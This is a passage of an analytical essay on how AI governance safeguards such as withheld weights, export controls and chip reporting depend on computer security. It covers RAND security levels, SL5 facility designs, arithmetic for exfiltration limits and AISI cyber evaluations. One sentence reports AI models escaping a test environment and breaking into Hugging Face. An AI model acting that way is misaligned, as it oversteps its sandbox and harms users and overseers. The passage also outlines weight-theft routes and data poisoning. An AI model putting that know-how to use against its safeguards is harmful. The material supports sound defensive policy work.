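# How far AI governance depends on computer security

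## What safeguards ask of computer security

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to control advanced AI. Computer security is the protection of machines and data against intruders. Many governance measures depend on computer security because they fail if an attacker gains access to a particular computer, cryptographic key or database.

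For example, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the public release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in common software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. Only a handful of organisations got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A decision like this, or a law requiring it, governs what the developer does. But anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it on their own hardware, outside the developer's filters and monitoring, even while the rule is still in force. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls stop being effective once a model is widely available, and that even restricted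 models can leak.

The claim that AI governance depends on information security predates these models. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser recommended information security as a career for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) made the case for its importance to AI. They expected states and other capable attackers to hack the developers of artificial general intelligence, their suppliers and anyone holding strategic information about them. They argued that better security would ease the competitive pressure on developers and make it harder for incautious groups to build such systems. They also thought it would take an extraordinary effort, because an AI company exposes so much software, hardware and staff to attack, and because most past attempts to protect projects that complex,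 including the Manhattan Project, had failed.

Most of the safeguards that governments and researchers propose for AI also depend on computer security. Release restrictions, licences and export rules depend on model weights staying secret. Some proposals would have chips report their location or what they are running, or shut down on a signed command. These require accurate reports from the chips and signing keys that only authorised people hold. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to training runs above a set number of operations (FLOP), depend on honest reporting of that number, and incident reporting depends on someone noticing the incident. Regulators and testing institutes collect companies' secrets and so become targets themselves. An AI treaty would need monitoring equipment that both the inspected country and its inspectors can trust, a problem that nuclear arms control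 specialists have worked on for decades.

### Four needs

A safeguard may need its data to stay secret (confidentiality) or accurate (integrity), the system to keep running (availability), or someone to notice a breach (detection).

Withheld weights depend on confidentiality, and a failure there is permanent, since no one can show that a thief has deleted the last copy.

A compute threshold depends on the integrity of the records used to enforce it. If meters in a data centre log the computation used in training, anyone who can edit the log can make a run appear to fall below the threshold. The obvious suspect is the company that owns the meters. Ordinary security practice is poorly suited to this problem because the owner of a system usually wants its records to be accurate.

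Treaty monitoring shows why availability matters. If a sensor in a data centre stops reporting for ten days, the inspector cannot tell whether the power failed or the host was hiding a training run. A host may therefore be able to cheat by staging a series of plausible breakdowns, without forging anything.

Incident reporting depends on detection. A law may require a developer to report stolen weights within days, but the deadline runs from when someone discovers the theft. In August 2026, after AI agents under evaluation had broken into outside systems, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that relying on detection alone after the fact "will not be enough". He is surely right about weights, but this is less clear for a treaty, since late discovery may still deter cheating if the other parties have time to respond.

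Many safeguards need several of these security properties together. For instance, a chip's report about itself has integrity only as long as a key inside the chip stays confidential.

### Digital signatures

That key produces digital signatures, which let someone check from a distance that a message comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The signer generates two linked keys, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's computer reduces the message to a short fingerprint, h, which changes completely if a single character of the message changes. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two large primes. The signing key is a third number, d. The signature is s = hᵈ mod n, the remainder after dividing hᵈ by n. Anyone with the public key can check the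 signature by computing sᵉ mod n and comparing the result with the fingerprint of the message received. This works because the signer has chosen d so that the second calculation undoes the first. Only the holder of d can make a signature, because nobody knows a practical way, on today's computers, to work out d from n and e without the two primes.

A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not that the message is true or that the key's owner is still the only one who has it. A forgery made with a stolen key passes the same check as a genuine message. The checker also has to know whose public key it is. This information usually comes from a certificate signed with another key, which may have a certificate of its own. The chain ends at the root of trust, a key that everyone accepts without further proof.

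### Three assumptions about attackers

A safeguard's value depends on who attacks it. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of AI systems in five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Three broader assumptions about the attacker are enough to compare whole classes of safeguard.

The optimistic possibility, *defence holds*, is that well-defended systems resist even leading states. Model weights can then stay secret on a networked cluster, and a government registry can stay accurate, as long as someone pays for the security and maintains it.

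The middle assumption, *networked systems fall*, is that a determined state can get into any networked system it prioritises, but not into isolated or physically guarded ones. It could then steal a model that serves customers over the internet, while a signing key on an offline machine in a vault would still be safe.

Under the most pessimistic assumption, attackers can also defeat hardware protections such as tamper-resistant chips and isolated systems. This matters most for safeguards built into chips, because the party under inspection often owns the chip and can take its time dismantling it.

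In all three, attackers steal keys or trick the machine that holds one into signing, without breaking the mathematics of signatures.

### What "offense dominates" leaves out

"Offense dominates in cyberspace" is a common claim among people who hold one of the darker assumptions, but it is too vague to plan with. The idea comes from Robert Jervis's 1978 work in international relations, which used the balance between attack and defense to assess how likely states are to fight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's. Some nearly cancel out, such as the argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once and the argument that an attacker must get through every layer of defense. Lohn doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, since people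 use the term for cost, damage, coercive power and even inconvenience.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) defines the balance between offence and defence as a relative advantage, particularly in the resources each side needs to succeed, and adds that it varies with the attacker, the defender and the situation. It still varies when AI is involved, and *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that one AI system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. Anyone making a claim about a governance safeguard therefore has to specify the attacker, the target and the time allowed.

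AI helps some attackers more than others. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled labour used to protect most targets, and that AI agents end the shortage by making tailored attacks cheap. Their attacker is a profit-seeker with thousands of possible victims, and they explicitly exclude state capabilities. A leading intelligence service presumably always had enough staff for its top target. Cheap attack labour may therefore change less for a frontier company whose weights such a service is already trying to steal than for a small auditor that criminals had previously ignored.

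Withers observes that the strongest AI models are expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford to use them across everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. A company with thousands of laptops faces this problem, but a defender protecting a single offline machine that holds a single key can concentrate too.

The longer a secret must be kept, the harder it is to protect. Withers notes that sophisticated cyberattacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, a limit reflected in their modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Such delays help protect a secret that has to last only a week, at least until AI shortens them. But model weights have to stay secret for as long as the model is dangerous, and the risk of theft accumulates. With a hypothetical 5% chance of theft each year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰,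 or about 40%.

### The balance in late 2026

Much of the public evidence on the attackers' side comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates at 20 hours of human work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

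AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which means roughly a sixfold increase in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. However, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and for many tasks the human time is an expert's guess.

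AISI followed with a harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

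The results come with substantial caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided, and that he expected models with comparable skills and downloadable weights during 2027. This evidence lends some support to the assumption that networked systems will be compromised,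 and it widens the set of attackers beyond states. It does not bear on isolated machines or tamper-resistant chips.

Defenders have the same tools. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the company, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos Preview to search its code and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. An earlier search with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls such defects "finite" and believes that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, which supports his view. If AI finds only the familiar kinds of flaw, but faster, the number left to find might shrink.

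Whether defenders can deplete the stock of flaws in software depends on how fast new code adds more. If developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove a tenth of the remaining stock each month, the stock settles at 100. Doubling the removal rate brings it to 50, which is a real gain but still leaves plenty for an attacker to exploit. The argument that defenders can deplete the stock is strongest for small programs that rarely change.

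Figures on actual attacks support both sides. By mid-2026, attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, about the same rate as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted them, thinks the evidence so far favours defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and saw attackers use one AI-found flaw within four days of its publication. These counts include only attacks that someone noticed, so they are most likely to miss a state quietly using an unknown flaw against a high-value target, which is the case that matters most for many AI safeguards.

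Finding a flaw also protects no one until users install the fix. Companies fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting last year, and many still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones, according to *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a Times Leader editorial otherwise hopeful about defence. The NCSC now advises fixing them within hours. A well-staffed AI company can perhaps manage that on its own servers, but a regulator that relies on thousands of chips in other people's data centres has to get each owner to install the update. A flaw in the silicon may have no software fix.

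## How model weights are protected, and against whom

A frontier model's weights exist in many places at once, and a thief needs only one complete copy. During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in memory, and the cluster regularly saves a full copy (a checkpoint) in case a machine fails. Researchers later load copies of the model to train it further, test it or study its inner workings. Once the company sells access, it puts more copies on inference servers, the machines that answer customers' requests.

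*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, distinguishes five environments where weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public service over the internet, and installations run by another organisation. It treats an extra, less secure copy as a separate attack route, because even excellent security around the main copy does not protect a checkpoint that someone forgot to delete. Thiergart, a leader of an industry group working towards security level 5 (SL5), said in her talk *Security* (2025) that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, although she expected companies to confine weights to data centres.

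Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so security depends as much on the software and people around a running model as on the storage. Most staff never need to read the weight file. A researcher can send inputs and receive results through a restricted interface that offers no easy way to copy the weights. RAND recommends such interfaces from SL3 upwards. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

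### RAND's attackers and levels

To build the levels, a RAND team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The team listed 38 ways to steal weights (attack vectors) in nine categories, from old software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team generally placed each defensive measure at the lowest level where the attack it stops becomes feasible.

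| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, tighter access, two independent layers of security |
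| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. A company also cannot make up for weakness in one category with strength in another, because even perfect software would not stop a bribed engineer.

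The scores summarise expert opinion, which was most divided about the strongest attackers, where public evidence is scarcest. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some believed that SL3's measures would already stop everyone, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, which is close to the assumption that networked systems will be breached.

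### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to close that gap. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation and can use access that a state has built up over decades.

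In this design, the company develops, trains and internally runs the protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Only machines in smaller zones of this network, called Weight Enclaves, may handle the weights directly. These machines run only code that the company has tested and signed, and researchers cannot open interactive coding sessions in an enclave. They can experiment more freely in the wider network, which also has confined machines for running experiments that the AI models have written. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave per second. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives.

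The building's secure areas also need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding to block electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the computers are doing, and interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. Two cleared people must be present at all times, and anyone without clearance needs an escort.

The draft aims to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028/2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to. It therefore covers facilities, hardware and staff vetting first. A company can change a software rule in weeks, but chip features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers can't influence a chip's architecture once the chip maker has settled it.

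Current chips do not fully protect model weights. The memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends on a trusted execution environment in a separate processor. This environment is meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this general approach, called confidential computing, and the security company Irregular has published a paper with Anthropic on using it for inference. But vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks, and researchers have broken some of these designs.

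Even a complete SL5 facility would have to trust its chip makers. The chips accept only firmware (the low-level software that controls them) signed by the manufacturer, so protecting the weights depends partly on protecting the manufacturer's signing key. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every later protection. The standard calls for inspecting and testing components, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components in China.

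The standard also depends on people whom a private company has vetted without a government's powers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting is good enough, and whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings. An isolated network still has to take in data, and training text or code from outside may contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave. The standard calls for holding incoming data in a separate area for screening, but acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

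### Secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a narrower scope, proposing SL5 facilities for running already-trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, an intruder who sends malicious code through the link for incoming requests can't get data back out through that link. Answers still have to leave the facility, so the outgoing link needs its own controls.

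Formal methods handle part of that problem. Engineers write down exactly what a protocol may do, such as which messages can pass between two parts of the system, and then prove mathematically that the design does nothing else. This is practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason to remove every feature the facility does not need.

A proof of this kind assumes that the written specification is correct. It cannot show that the specification covers every way data might leak, or that the factory built the circuit as designed. A secure inference facility also cannot protect weights that someone has already stolen from the training cluster.

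RAND argues that organisations can build these facilities today with proven technologies, but its 2026 design gives up much of the ability to use frontier AI fully. The design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. These limits make the claim less of a reversal of RAND's 2024 view than it may seem. They also reduce its conflict with a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the lead author of the original framework. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* said that no existing facility or security plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its confidence is in the component technologies, and a complete facility still has to be built and tested against skilled attackers.

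### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are so large that defenders can greatly delay their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the network, which they cannot do for a password or an email archive. If a model takes up W bytes and at most r bytes can leave the network each second, copying it out takes at least t = W/r seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. Copying it out would take about 28 hours at 10 MB/s and about 116 days at 100 KB/s.

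A limit in hardware works even when an intruder controls all the software behind it, but the intruder may be able to shorten the wait. Compressing the weights from one byte per parameter to half a byte would cut the 116 days to 58, though it would make the model somewhat worse. An intruder who has broken into ten facilities that hold the same model needs to copy only a tenth of the file from each, which takes less than 12 days even at the full byte per parameter. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to account for every facility that holds a copy.

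A limit on the transfer rate gives the company time, which helps only if something stops the theft before it finishes. A security team might notice the intruder and cut the link, leaving the thief with a fragment of the weights. But RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Protecting 1 TB for five years without relying on detection would require a limit of about 6 KB/s.

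Such limits leave little room for legitimate output. If a model writes 50 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, or roughly 200 bytes of text, a limit of 6 KB/s allows about 30 simultaneous answers, and 100 KB/s allows 500. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 MB/s. At that speed, an intruder who took over the whole stream could remove the terabyte in 83 minutes, and one who hid stolen data in 1% of the stream would need less than six days.

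RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different kind of use. A research group that needs only short summaries of its results can work under a severe limit, but a popular chatbot cannot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They suggest reducing those outputs, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

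Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre can be useful even if some still leaks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which concerns inspectors who do not trust a data centre's owner, argues that tolerating a slow leak makes the defences much cheaper. At 1 KB/s, for example, a terabyte would take about 32 years to leak.

Some losses do not depend on the speed of the link. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, which is the reason for the guards and the two-person rule. A model's answers are also valuable, even without the weights. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

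### How secure the companies are

Thiergart, who works with AI companies, said in May 2025 that they did not publicly state their security level. She informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. If she was right, most of them could not then count on stopping a well-organised criminal group or a malicious employee, let alone a state.

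Companies' promises were not much more reassuring. Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. He read OpenAI's framework as committing the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He blamed incentives, since a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model and may fall behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

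By 2026 more of the industry was at least working on the problem. The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Standard, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard's 2028/2029 target suggests its authors did not think SL5 was available to companies in March 2026.

An outside auditor would also need a standard to audit against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines the gaps in existing standards for AI data centres, which face both capable states and sophisticated insiders. The agenda for a July workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.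 A regulator who wanted to require "SL3" in a licence could cite RAND's benchmark, but RAND says explicitly that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

No theft of a leading company's secret frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Unauthorised access to other AI assets has been confirmed. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, exposing internal datasets and user credentials.

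The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about never became public.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A few stolen ideas might therefore save a rival years of work.

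These insights are difficult to protect because they are small and many people need them. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Limiting outgoing data is useless for protecting them, since 10 KB of notes takes a tenth of a second to send over a 100 KB/s link. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated attacks using human intelligence or weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees also sometimes reveal too much at conferences without any attack. Others take documents in bulk. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

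The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. At the two highest of the report's five levels for insights, companies may have to build isolated facilities and restrict researchers' travel and communication. Thiergart doubts that AI companies could work under the extreme compartmentalisation of US government programmes, because it would slow their research too much. Compartmentalisation does conflict with research, since companies usually hire researchers to share and combine ideas.

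Stolen know-how is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights because the thief still needs data and an expensive training run. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a stolen model might have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone without a large supply of chips would therefore gain far more from the weights. But a state that already has the chips may gain more from a series of good ideas than from any one model, and securing the weights alone would do little to preserve a lead over it. Stolen weights also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

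### Whether raising the cost is enough

Some security specialists think that no file in daily use can be protected from a leading state. The number of possible attack routes supports this view, and so does the low cost to states of each additional attack. RAND points out that a state builds hacking tools and networks of agents for many operations, so one more target costs it far less than the total price of those capabilities suggests. An established intelligence service may therefore spend very little to break a defence that would cost a newcomer $10 million.

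Thiergart argues that security does not have to be perfect, because companies can make attacks much more expensive even if they cannot rule them out. A leading state may have a large budget and can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but it has only a handful of top-priority ones. If a company reliably stops standard operations, the state has to use one of its top-priority operations and give up some other target.

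Delaying a theft also helps. If training efficiency kept improving at its past rate, matching a given model would take only an eighth of the computation two years later, so a state that stole the weights then would gain much less of an advantage than one that stole them in the first week. This is a better argument for protecting a commercial or military lead than for preventing misuse, because a dangerous model stays dangerous, and more people can train one like it as the computation required falls. Delay reduces the danger of misuse only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by repairing the software that the model can attack.

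The strength of the reply seems to depend on how the company uses the model. If it serves millions of people from many data centres, the pessimists have the better case, because there are many copies, the systems have to stay online, and they send out too much data for a limit on outgoing traffic to be useful. If the model stays in one or two isolated buildings and does internal research, making theft harder could plausibly hold off even a leading state for a long time, if the chips and the vetting turn out to be good enough. So far, companies have had a strong commercial reason to serve their models widely. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to change as AI systems take over AI research, since a company would then earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

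## Release, licensing and export rules that assume weights stay secret

Rules about who may use an AI model bind people and companies, such as a developer who has promised not to release it or an exporter who needs a licence. The rules control who can use the model only as long as those people and companies hold every copy of its weights.

A US government order in June 2026 showed how much control a government can have over AI models when their weights stay secret. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 or to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic could not block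 only foreign nationals at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer.

The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order four days later. The order, a letter to one company, had kept Fable 5 from customers everywhere for more than two weeks. A government could not cut off access this way to a model that thousands of people had downloaded or that a thief had copied.

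### Why a leak is permanent

Weights are files that can be easily copied, so they are hard to recall once they have been published or stolen. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, notes that a platform such as Hugging Face can remove published weights, but anyone who has already downloaded them can still pass them on. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to each other, so no single operator can withdraw them. In an industry letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

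If someone steals the weights of a model that its developer decided not to release, the theft in effect releases the model to the thief alone. This can be worse than publishing the weights, which gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers and lets everyone know it is out. After a secret theft, the thief can use the model to search hospital software for flaws while most hospitals still can't use it to find those flaws themselves.

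But a thief may guard the copy as carefully as the developer did. An intelligence service that steals a model for its own use has little reason to share it with criminals, so the developer's refusal to release the model still keeps it from them. A rule's effect after a theft depends heavily on who the thief is and whether they publish the model.

### The day after a theft

Restricted access is the simplest case. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had given only a small group of testers the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, much as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview partners. Immediately after a theft, such a policy no longer restrains the thief, but it still keeps the model from everyone else without approved access. The partners also keep any head start they have had in repairing their software. AISI's tests of Astra with its safeguards switched off are probably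 a better guide to what a thief would have than the product customers use.

Company safety thresholds have a similar weakness. A company promises to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests show it has reached some dangerous level of ability. Many of these safeguards run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it by retraining the model. A threshold therefore reduces the danger of theft only if it also requires the company to improve its security. The improvements have to be in place before testing, because the weights already exist by then and someone could steal them before the company knows which threshold the model has crossed.

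A government that licensed developers could refuse permission to train or release certain models. A regulator could make good security a condition of the licence, which might prevent a theft. After a theft, the regulator could fine the developer or suspend its licence, but suspension would take the model away only from lawful users. The White House has chosen a voluntary review of cyber capabilities before release, which is weaker than a licence and covers only closed models. Tech Brew suggests one reason for excluding open models is that anyone can download their weights and strip out the safeguards, which would make the review "pretty toothless".

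Theft undermines a pause most if the thief is a rival outside the agreement. Suppose the leading developers agree to stop training stronger models for a year. An outsider that steals their best model can keep training it while they wait, and so overtake them without first having to catch up on its own. If the outsider lacks the chips for further training, it can run the stolen model as it is, but the pause still limits how strong its models can become.

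### Export controls on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first US export control on model weights. It created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau worried that such models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks.

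The rule treated weights much like sensitive equipment. Companies from a list of favoured countries could hold them in most of the world without a licence if the facilities met specified security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced abroad with controlled American chips, and over retrained or compressed versions. It warned cloud providers that weights trained for a foreign company were likely to leave the country because of their "digital nature".

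None of this was ever tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the storage requirements. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says the administration rescinded it, while Mayer Brown says the policy was not to enforce it.

An export licence requirement does not stop a thief, but the broad claim over modified copies could still have had some effect after a theft. A legitimate cloud company would have risked prosecution by hosting stolen weights, as would a start-up by selling a retrained version. That risk would have discouraged open commercial use but done little to stop an intelligence service from running the model in its own buildings.

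The rule also exempted published weights. *The open-weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this left most open development outside the controls, so the US could not effectively restrict the spread of advanced capabilities. The exemption made legal sense, because nobody can stop the export of a file that is already on computers around the world. But it meant the rule's value depended on how far the controlled models stayed ahead of the published ones.

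Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce objected in January 2025 to the American rule's controls on chips and "model parameters". On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed its own rule, which would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporters must register transfers of any of the 40 while the ministry decides on the final version. The draft would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

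Large models would need a licence instead. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the requirement covers weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. It applies to any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the computation threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had more than two trillion parameters, and the ranking test could cover many more.

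The Chinese draft, like the American rule, does not control weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this encourages companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The draft also leaves unclear whether weights that a thief had posted online would count as public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, so the effect on future open releases depends on how the ministry uses its discretion.

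Some companies have already become more cautious. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Weakening the model itself has an advantage over filtering on a server, because anyone who steals the weights gets the weakened model. But Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no current method eliminates the risk.

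The two governments also treat online access to models differently. China's draft leaves ordinary online access uncontrolled, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The June order to Anthropic treated such access as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel because the Commerce Department had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

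### How much delay secrecy buys

Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model and plans to hold it back for 12 months of safety work. Its rivals are 4 months behind. A simple way to measure the delay is to count the months until a given group of users can run an equivalent model without the developer's safeguards. This is the smallest of three numbers: the planned 12 months, the time until the group obtains a stolen copy, and the time until someone publishes equivalent weights.

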